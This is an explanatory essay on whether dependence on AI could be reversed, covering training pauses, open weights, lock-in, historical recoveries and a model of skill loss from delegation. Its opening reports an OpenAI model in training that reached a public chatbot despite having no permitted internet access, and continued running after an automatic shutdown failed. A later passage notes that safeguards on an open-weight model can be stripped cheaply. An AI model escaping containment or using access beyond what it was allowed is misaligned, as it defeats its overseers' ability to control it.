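The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and noticing the problem can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

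OpenAI had announced stricter procedures a month earlier. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they called for an alert within 30 minutes and an immediate pause if staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The September alert came well within 30 minutes, but the model kept running long after the deadline for a pause.

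OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the second such pause in under three months. OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further with simulated attacks. During the summer it had suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had also put its largest planned run on hold. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

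These pauses are evidence that a leading company can interrupt valuable work for a safety reason, even while competitors continue. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could reduce society's use of AI, because both concerned models in development, and hospitals, banks and courts could keep using models already available. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or pausing some work, but that "neither is stopping".

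A pause in training slows the growth of the driver without lowering its level. It could help if the main danger is that AI is changing faster than institutions can adapt, but two weeks is very little time for an institution that needs ten years to train a judge. To help such institutions much, pauses would have to be far longer or be repeated, and other companies would have to refrain from making up the lost progress.

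### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. It loses that ability once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it first among models with downloadable weights. Moonshot has no way to delete the copies that other people hold, even if it deletes its own.

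Developers can also build safeguards into a model, but these may not last once the weights are public. A recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu is unusually good at cyberattacks, and the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that users can strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

If AI capability is the driver, published weights set a floor below which it cannot fall. A government could stop companies from training better models, but people would still have the best ones already published. Each new release can raise this floor but not lower it. If the threshold for some harmful change lay below the floor, halting further development would not bring society back across it. People would have to change the system itself, for example by making computer networks harder to attack.

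A model's use is easier to reduce than its availability. Large-scale use needs chips, electricity and data centres, which governments can tax or restrict, and most hospitals would probably stop using a model if the law required it. The floor on availability therefore matters more when a few determined users are enough to cause the harm, as in a cyberattack, than when the harm comes from millions of ordinary users, most of whom obey the law.

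Public weights make a model difficult to withdraw, but they can also make a society more resilient. A hospital that runs its own copy does not lose it when the supplier goes bankrupt or raises its prices.

### Replacing AI that is already in use

In November 2026, the chairmen of two House committees warned about American companies' growing use of Chinese AI models. They said that if these models become entrenched, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

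In an earlier case, a congressional committee warned in 2012 that network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

AI models are easier to replace than phone equipment but can be harder to find. Replacing software requires no work on cell towers, and the House Homeland Security Committee itself estimates that replacing a model can take "months of work". A phone company can locate its equipment, but a model may reach a business inside another company's product, under a new name and with no record of its origin, so the business may not know it has anything to remove. The estimate of several years is therefore plausible for a whole economy, but it rests mainly on an analogy, and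 the chairmen were arguing for tighter rules.

Their proposals would also replace one AI with another. One of their main recommendations is to build American alternatives to the Chinese models, but a company that switched would depend on AI as much as before. The cost of changing suppliers is therefore a poor guide to the cost of working without AI. An airline that swaps one AI booking assistant for another has to retest its software, while one that gives up such assistants has to hire and train people to do the work.

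### Why withdrawal becomes harder with time

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur explains how a technology can become hard to displace even if it is not the best one available. He considers two technologies, A and B, that become more useful as more people adopt them. Some buyers naturally prefer A and others prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

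Suppose a buyer values technology B at 10 points more than technology A, and each existing user of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. Once A has over 100 more users than B, even this buyer will choose A. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. A chance run of early buyers may have decided the outcome, and B loses even if it would have served people better with the same number of users. Economists call this path dependence, because the result depends on the order of past events.

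AI could gain an advantage over human work in a similar way. As more companies use it, software makers design their products for it, customers come to expect instant answers, and fewer agencies supply trained staff. A company that would rather employ people may then be unable to afford them. Some suppliers may seek this effect. The House Homeland Security Committee cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meant to create lasting dependence.

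Arthur's model fits AI in general better than it fits any particular AI product. American companies adopted Chinese AI models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough, which suggests the companies had little loyalty to existing suppliers. In Arthur's model, buyers also choose only once and the advantages of size never run out, but real companies can reconsider, especially after a serious failure. So a country might change its AI suppliers every few years and still find it harder each time to do without AI.

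Long-term spending commitments would also make withdrawing AI expensive and politically difficult, though not physically impossible. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes data centres, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. A company that has to pay for a building even when it is idle has a strong reason to keep using it, and its lenders and landlords have reasons to oppose restrictions on AI. But a lease doesn't oblige a company to run AI. If demand collapsed or the law changed, companies could use the buildings for other computing or leave them empty and take the loss.

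David Collingridge described the resulting problem for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Under the overshoot rule, this combination of late knowledge and slow change would be especially dangerous near a threshold. Suppose officials need three years to recognise a harm, two to agree on a response and five to carry it out. If they could do all this in five years instead of ten, society could survive a peak four times as high.

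Collingridge thought control was still possible. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that are cheap to correct if they turn out to be mistaken, and keeping alternatives available. For AI, that might mean contracts that a hospital can end at short notice, records of which models it uses, and regular practice at working without them. These measures take money and effort even if nothing goes wrong, but they don't require anyone to predict which harm will occur.

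History also gives reasons to doubt that dependence is usually permanent. Countries phased out leaded petrol and the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, although industries had relied on both for decades. Germany got over a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010 and closed its last reactors in 2023. Removing Huawei equipment from American phone networks cost billions of dollars, but nobody doubted that the networks could survive it.

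In all these cases people had a substitute, such as unleaded petrol, safer refrigerants, other power stations or another company's equipment. The substitute for AI will often be a person who can do the work. An organisation that has kept enough skilled people can withdraw AI with some losses, as Germany did with its reactors. One that has let those skills disappear must train new staff before it can begin, which uses up years of the time it has left to get back below the threshold.

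## How societies have recovered from disasters and from autocracy

People have recovered from stock market crashes, plague, bombing and dictatorship. This does not guarantee that they could recover from an AI catastrophe, but anyone who claims that such a catastrophe would be irreversible should be able to name something that helped people recover in the past and would be missing this time.

### Two failures of automated systems

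In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about half an hour. The main indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell a further 5–6% within minutes, according to the official summary quoted by TraderPlanet (2010).

In the regulators' account, an investment company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. In one 14-second period, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the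 algorithm sold faster even though few new buyers had appeared.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to rise even though the algorithm kept selling for several more minutes. Some individual shares were still falling, and a few sold for a penny, but most shares were close to their earlier prices by 3 p.m. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

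Explaining the crash took much longer than reversing it. Regulators collected data on over 19 billion shares and price quotes for every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), and published their final report almost five months after the crash. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the two agencies that had investigated, still argued in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The regulators acted before they had a full explanation. In June 2010 they introduced a rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, and they later added limits on how far a price can jump.

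The crash was easy to reverse partly because it damaged little except prices. The companies still had their factories and customers, so investors had good reason to buy their shares again. The exchanges could also stop trading without relying on the traders, and they had complete records and the authority to cancel trades.

An outage at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, was harder to undo. On 20 October 2025, two automated programs interfered with each other and erased the network address of a database service in Virginia. The automation could not repair the error, so engineers restored the address by hand, in under three hours. But by then the system that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that the attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

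Correcting the original error therefore did not restore service. The engineers had to change the state of the system directly, as the managers did when they removed fish from murky lakes. According to Amazon's account, the engineers had no established procedure for this situation. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system to clear the queue, and normal service returned about 15 hours after the outage began.

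### Plague and bombed cities

The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, according to figures cited by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. England's population fell from nearly five million before the plague to about half that soon afterwards. Later outbreaks kept it low, and it did not return to its earlier level until the seventeenth century.

Living standards recovered much sooner. The survivors had more land and tools per person, and the real wages of English labourers roughly doubled over the next century. In 1351 Parliament tried to hold wages at pre-plague levels, but employers competed for scarce workers and often paid more. But workers did not gain everywhere. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later tied peasants more tightly to the land, so a shortage of labour helped people most where they could leave.

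Cities destroyed in war have often recovered within decades. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 cities. Most of the cities regained their former size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years, and even Hiroshima returned to its pre-war growth trend by about 1975. Davis and Weinstein were testing whether a city has several stable sizes, so that a large enough shock would move it permanently from one to another, and they found no sign of this.

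These cities had help that survivors of a worldwide collapse would lack. Japan still had a government, farmland and undamaged towns, and it received aid from the United States. The result is good evidence that a city can lose buildings and many residents without being permanently changed, but it is little evidence of what would happen if every country collapsed together.

### Could survivors rebuild industry?

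Rodriguez has examined that question in two essays. The first is about survival after catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% or 99.99% of the world's population. Rodriguez thinks extinction within a generation would be unlikely in all three cases. Survivors could live on leftover food and supplies for one to ten years while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. She thinks the chance of extinction would pass 50% only if the population fell to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people.

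Part of the argument is that scattered groups would face different dangers. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. Independence matters more than the number of groups. If there were a 10% chance that a single cause, such as an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI system, would kill everyone, the risk of extinction would be at least 10% however many groups there were.

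In the second essay, Rodriguez estimates how long survivors reduced to hunting and gathering would take to rebuild an industrial society. Her best guess is that the conditions for an industrial revolution arise about once in 10,000 years. Surviving machines, books and skills might speed up recovery by a factor of 3 to 90, so she estimates 100 to 3,700 years. Her pessimistic range is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

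Sceptics point out that people have already burned much of the most accessible coal and oil. The philosopher William MacAskill (2022) is optimistic about recovery except in a world that has used up its fossil fuels. He recommends an essay by Lewis Dartnell, which concludes that rebuilding industry without them would be difficult. Rodriguez replies that a lot of accessible coal remains. One surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Charcoal could also replace some coal, but she doubts there would be enough resources to rebuild after many collapses.

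Lost knowledge could be a bigger obstacle. Rodriguez describes islanders in Vanuatu who forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and became trapped on their island. For centuries, Europeans largely lost the ability to make concrete, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Modern survivors would have books, including those in around 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books can explain crop rotation and hygiene, but they are much less useful for skills learned through practice, such as surgery.

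Rodriguez puts the odds of eventual recovery at 97% to 99.99%, based on the time needed for recovery and an annual risk of natural extinction of 1 in 870,000. At that rate, people would have about a 97% chance of surviving for 30,000 years. The calculation assumes that they would rebuild industry if they lived long enough, which is the point in dispute. It also leaves out wars and other disasters that people might cause in the meantime.

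Rodriguez released the essay as an unfinished draft and warned that parts of it were probably wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for a very long time. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), MacAskill doubts that climate change would cause a collapse, partly because richer countries could adapt. That argument does not answer Rodriguez's concern, because the survivors of a collapse would no longer be rich.

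### Disasters that leave nobody to study them

The figure of 1 in 870,000 comes from the long survival of the genus *Homo*, which includes modern humans and their extinct relatives. But this evidence has an observer selection problem. Only a species that has survived can look back on its own record, so people can never find a human extinction in their past, however likely one was.

Suppose 1,000 planets each had a 90% chance of losing all their inhabitants over the past million years, and another 1,000 each had a 1% chance. About 100 of the dangerous planets and 990 of the safe ones would still have inhabitants. Historians on all of them would find an unbroken record of survival, and those on the dangerous planets would be wrong to find it reassuring. Concluding that a surviving historian probably lives on a safe planet, because about ten times as many of those remain, assumes that the two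 kinds were equally common at the start. Philosophers also disagree about whether our own existence should count as evidence in this way.

Fossils of other mammals offer a partial check, since people could have found them whether or not those species survived. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which suggests that the natural risk to humans is low too. Neither record covers dangers that only an industrial society can create.

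The selection problem applies only to disasters that would have left no observers, so it doesn't distort the history of financial crashes or dictatorships, which people live through and write about. That makes political history a better guide to whether societies can escape bad governments, although none of those governments had advanced AI.

### How often countries recover from autocracy

In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) examined every country's record from 1900 to 2022 using the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. They define a country as becoming substantially more autocratic when its score falls by at least 0.10. They count the decline as reversed if a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years after the fall ends.

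Of the 204 declines that had finished, 98 (48%) were followed by such a reversal. The share was 42% before the mid-1990s and 70% afterwards. On average, a country's democracy score fell for 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 and rose for 3.7, so recovery, including the years at the low, took about twice as long as the decline. In 93% of the reversals, the country ended up at least roughly as democratic as before.

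The other 52% of declines were not necessarily permanent. The five-year rule excludes Chile, where Augusto Pinochet took power in 1973 and lost a vote on his rule in 1988. It also excludes Argentina's dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, because six years passed between the end of the decline and the start of the recovery.

The figures can also overstate recovery. After nearly half the reversals, the country was still an autocracy, often because it had been one to begin with. A later V-Dem Institute brief covers only democracies that broke down, and finds that 54% of those in the last 30 years became democracies again through such a reversal.

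Many of these recoveries did not last. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, found that nearly 90% of the countries that had returned to democracy since 1994 failed to keep the level of democracy they had regained for five years, whereas more than 80% of those that returned before 1994 kept it. A country can fail this test without becoming a dictatorship again. Bianchi and colleagues blame officials and laws left over from the previous government, new leaders who want to keep their predecessors' powers, and a less favourable international climate.

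Zambia's voters removed an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021, and the new government stopped treating criticism of the president as a crime. By 2025 the country was sliding back towards autocracy, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which counted 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic and 18 that were becoming more democratic.

Recovery can come after many years. Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's April 2026 election after 16 years in power, although V-Dem had classified the country as an autocracy since 2018. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) identifies 27 cases since 1999 in which elected leaders eroded democracy. Twenty of these leaders left office without completing a transition to authoritarian rule, and 15 had successors who stopped or reversed the damage. Only two of the 27, in Nicaragua and Venezuela, built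 consolidated authoritarian systems.

The studies suggest that autocracy is often reversible but that a change of government does not complete the recovery. Some countries seem never to settle into either democracy or autocracy. Argentina, for example, had five reversals between 1930 and 1974, with repeated military coups in between.

### What made recovery possible

Of the 20 leaders who left office in the study by Corrales and Stokes, six lost elections and six had to leave because of term limits. Even an unfair election gave people a date to organise around, and turnout rose sharply in the six cases where voters removed the leader. In Poland, Brazil, Zambia and Senegal, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also credits independent groups that told citizens what their leaders were doing, and opposition parties that formed broad coalitions.

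Other countries needed outside help. Denmark and the Netherlands regained their democracies after the Second World War because foreign armies defeated the German occupiers. Foreign powers can also keep a dictator in place, and Nord and colleagues suggest that Cold War support for authoritarian governments helps explain why fewer democratic declines were reversed in that period. No foreign power could support or overthrow a regime that controlled the whole world.

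A ruler's death can give a country a chance to leave autocracy, but it is not enough on its own. After Francisco Franco died in 1975, Spain's unelected parliament voted by 425 to 59 for reforms that ended his system, as flyingpenguin's *How often do authoritarian regimes willingly and peacefully give up power?* recounts. In Zambia, democracy had already begun to decline when the president died in 2014, and the country became more autocratic under his successor.

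Rulers have also needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. On the night of Chile's 1988 vote, the head of the air force told reporters that Pinochet had lost. The government had not yet admitted it, and his statement made the result much harder to deny. AI could weaken this check by doing work that rulers have always needed people to do.

Longer declines also seem harder to recover from fully. Nord and colleagues found seven reversals that left a country much less democratic than it was before the decline, and in these the initial decline had lasted 5.6 years on average, about twice as long as usual. Seven cases are too few to prove much, and a slow decline may have causes that also hinder recovery. But the pattern makes sense, because a government that has years to replace judges and close newspapers leaves fewer people who know how to run independent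 courts and newspapers.

Recovery from technical failures also depends on experienced people. Amazon's engineers had no instructions for the failure they faced in 2025, but they fixed it because they understood how the system worked.

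## How reliance on AI could erode skill and independent belief

If a profession hands most of its work to AI, fewer of its members will gain or keep the kind of understanding that Amazon's engineers relied on, and the profession may find it harder to take the work back. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this risk with a pair of equations. The model includes a state of dependence that is very hard to leave, so it is useful for studying whether people could recover lost skills.

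### The skill and delegation equations

The model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human skill, where 1 means full competence. D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part of the equation is learning, and α sets its speed. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, so learning is multiplied by 1 − D. They also improve more slowly as they approach mastery, which gives the factor 1 − H. The factor H + ε is there because new skill builds on old, and ε, set at 0.01, represents the education that lets a complete beginner start. The second part is forgetting. Its speed is set by β, and people forget faster when they have more skill to lose or delegate more of their work.

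Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D).

K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, so that K − H is positive, and less when it is worse. The constant γ sets how strongly people respond to this difference, and δ sets how strongly they copy others who delegate. The factors D and 1 − D make delegation grow slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end.

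As long as K is below 1, the model has two stable states, one where people have full skill and delegate nothing, and one where they have no skill and delegate everything. People who delegate lose skill, which widens the AI's advantage and gives them more reason to delegate. When K reaches 1, the skilled state stops being stable.

Reducing K afterwards does not restore the skill. The dependent state remains stable even when K is zero, because people keep copying one another. This extreme hysteresis exposes a weakness in the model, since people cannot delegate work to an AI that can do nothing.

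### The threshold near 0.85

In the equations, the skilled state persists until K reaches 1, but Park and colleagues emphasise a threshold of about 0.85. This comes from a simulation of 100 people whose skill and delegation also vary at random. They ran it 50 times for each value of K. Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it was 0.594 when K was 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95.

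Park and colleagues think random variation pushes people across the border between the two basins of attraction before K reaches 1. The threshold also depends on how skilled people are, and how much they already delegate, when the AI arrives. The simulated people in the paper begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work, so an AI with a K of 0.85 is better than they are from the start. Under the paper's equations and standard settings, this population becomes dependent even without random variation. A population that starts with a skill of 0.95 and delegates only 2% of its work stays skilled even when K is 0.90.

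To estimate K for real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI scores by expert scores on a general knowledge test, a programming test, and medical and legal exams. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. Newer systems would probably be at or close to 1, the maximum. Taken literally, the model then implies that skilled people will eventually give up their work to AI wherever it matches them. But rules and motives can keep delegation low even when K is high. Computers have outplayed every human at chess for about two decades, yet people still become excellent players because they enjoy the game and tournaments forbid computer help.

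The risk also depends on how many skills a technology replaces. Park and colleagues say calculators are safe because they replace only arithmetic, a tiny share of what people do with their minds, whereas AI can replace many skills at once.

### AI failures and mandatory practice

In the simulations, unreliable AI left people more skilled than reliable AI did. With K at 0.9 and AI that never failed, average skill ended at 0.127. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, skill ended at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high, because each failure made people do the work themselves.

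A rule that requires people to do some of their tasks without AI has a similar effect. These are the results with K at 0.9 and AI that also failed 5% of the time:

| Tasks done without AI by rule | Final average skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues stress that doing 20% of tasks without AI, or one day a week, preserves 92% more skill than having no rule. But skill without a rule falls so low that people who practice this much still end up with less than a third of full skill, barely above the level of 0.3 that the paper treats as collapse. To keep even half, they have to do 40% of their tasks without AI, which would give up much of its benefit. The paper's results therefore support mandatory practice in principle, but suggest that one day a week would be too little once AI is this capable.

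Aviation already has a milder version of such a policy. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that airline pilots fly by hand more often. Pilots can do this during quiet parts of a flight with little downside. A hospital would find it harder to justify withholding AI that might help a patient, so it might have doctors practise without AI on old cases instead.

### How long relearning takes

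Park and colleagues call the dependent state practically irreversible. They estimate that relearning a skill from nothing takes roughly 1/(αε) units of time, which is 2,000 units when ε is 0.01 and α has their standard value of 0.05. They conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

Their equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop delegating altogether, D is zero and the equation becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H). The time that skill takes to climb from zero to one half is then

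t = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)],

or about 4.6/α. With α at 0.05, that is 92 units. The longer estimate would make sense if people kept learning at the crawl at which they begin, but in this equation each gain in skill speeds up further learning. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues themselves report a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is almost exactly what the equation gives for a climb from 0.01 to one half. Under full delegation and the standard forgetting rate of 0.03, skill takes about 154 units to fall from 1 to 0.01. People in the model can regain half their skill in less time than they took to lose nearly all of it.

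Converting this into years requires a value for α, but none of the studies of lost skill behind the model measured how fast people relearn. Park and colleagues estimate α from national school scores, at 0.013. If that is a yearly rate, relearning half a skill from nothing would take about 350 years. Yet children go from knowing no mathematics to taking the exams of 15-year-olds in about ten years, so the estimate can't be the speed at which people learn.

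In the model, people therefore stay unskilled unless something lowers delegation. They have no reason to stop using an AI that is better than they are, so an employer, a law or a long outage has to make them stop, and they have to keep practising for a long time. If they are free to delegate again while K is still higher than H, delegation grows again and they lose the skill. With K at 0.9, people would have to regain about 90% of full skill before they would choose to do the work themselves. Once K reaches 1, they could never get far enough ahead of the AI to make that choice, and only a permanent rule or some other motive would keep them in practice.

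A hospital that can't give up AI all at once could retrain its staff in small groups while the others kept relying on it. That would take longer, but it could work if some experienced teachers were left. Park and colleagues find that recovery is 2.8 times as fast when ε is 0.25 instead of 0.01, so they recommend protecting training programmes, written procedures and apprenticeships.

### Doctors who used AI to find growths

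During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 very experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

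The doctors may have paid less attention after getting used to the AI's help, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled to 1,382. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than before the centres introduced AI. Since such tools usually raise detection, a change in patients or workload may have lowered it both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. They also did not test whether detection recovered after the centres stopped using AI.

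*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence that doctors had lost skill in only this one study.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

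| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill might have disappeared once the AI was gone. Their trial can't confirm this because the Norwegian doctors always worked with AI during the middle phase. They may have lost skill and regained it, or never lost any. Either way, the result is evidence against a lasting loss after a few months of use.

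This study is weaker evidence about heavy reliance. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is also wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland.

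Other studies are also reassuring but have similar limits. Pedersen and colleagues describe a Japanese study in which detection without AI did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors may have improved with experience over that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on their own. All these tools mark a spot on a screen while the doctor still does the examination, and an AI that did the whole job would leave doctors far less to practise.

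### Students who used GPT-4 and GPT-5

Experiments with students provide stronger evidence that AI can cause worse performance, because the researchers randomly chose who used it. For *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions for nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without any help. Some classes practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some with only their books.

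Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils with the ordinary chatbot mostly asked for the answer and copied it, although the chatbot was right only about half the time. These pupils did not realise that they had learned less.

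This shows that pupils learn less when AI does their practice for them, which supports the factor 1 − D in the model. It does not show that they forgot something they already knew well, and Bastani and colleagues did not retest them later to see whether they caught up. Park and colleagues claim that pupils who kept practising recovered fully while the others had a persistent deficit, but the experiment did not test either claim.

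In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler skill on adults. In their first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems. Some had help from GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

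Part of that gap came from how the study selected participants. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the AI helped some weak participants pass this test, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment, they recruited 667 people and selected them by a test taken before any AI use. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the other group solved 77%, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

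How people used the AI seems to matter. The 61% of users who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Liu and colleagues did not assign people to these groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the first test. People also started the final problems minutes after losing the AI, so they may have been annoyed or out of rhythm, and this effect could be gone by the next day.

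Across these studies, people often perform worse just after they lose AI help, especially if the AI had been giving them answers. Only the Norwegian trial followed people for months after removing the AI, and it found no lasting loss. Nobody has yet tested people who delegated almost all of a skill for years, which is the case that matters most for the model.

### What school scores can show

Park and colleagues also compare their model with mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The average for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. But they use the spread of smartphones and internet access to represent delegation, and the data end in the year ChatGPT came out, so they contain almost nothing about AI.

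Several curves fit the average well because it has only seven data points. The skill equation explains 92% of the variation, and logistic decay, a smooth S-shaped decline, explains 88%. On a standard measure that balances accuracy against complexity, the two differ by 1.7, and statisticians usually treat a difference below 2 as too small to choose between models. More than half of the fall, 17 of the 28 points, came after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures.

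A wider comparison of 15 countries is more favourable to the model. It fits 102 scores with three parameters, while simpler curves need 16 or 30 to do slightly better. But Park and colleagues use only the first equation and take the level of delegation from the internet data. The trap depends on the second equation, in which loss of skill leads to more delegation, and the school scores do not test that equation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence bears on the rates of decline and not on the two stable states, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

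To test the trap itself, researchers would have to follow people after their AI use had fallen and see whether they recovered once they had time and opportunity to practise.

### Could people learn other skills instead?

People who stop doing one task usually start doing another. An accountant who no longer adds up columns may become better at advising clients, and few people regret losing the ability to calculate square roots by hand. Counting only the skills people give up would exaggerate the harm.

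Park and colleagues test this reply by adding a second skill to the model. When AI is good at only the first skill, and people spend all the time they save on the second, their average skill rises slightly above its earlier level. When AI becomes good at both, people lose both skills, however they divide their time. Park and colleagues conclude that new skills can delay the collapse but not prevent it.

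That result follows largely from the assumption that people stop practising whatever AI does better. The model also includes only two skills, so it leaves out new kinds of work and people who keep up an old skill out of interest. The reply is therefore stronger than the simulation suggests as an argument about people's lives in general, but it is weaker as an argument about recovery, because if AI fails in a hospital, the staff's talent for advising patients will not help them read scans.

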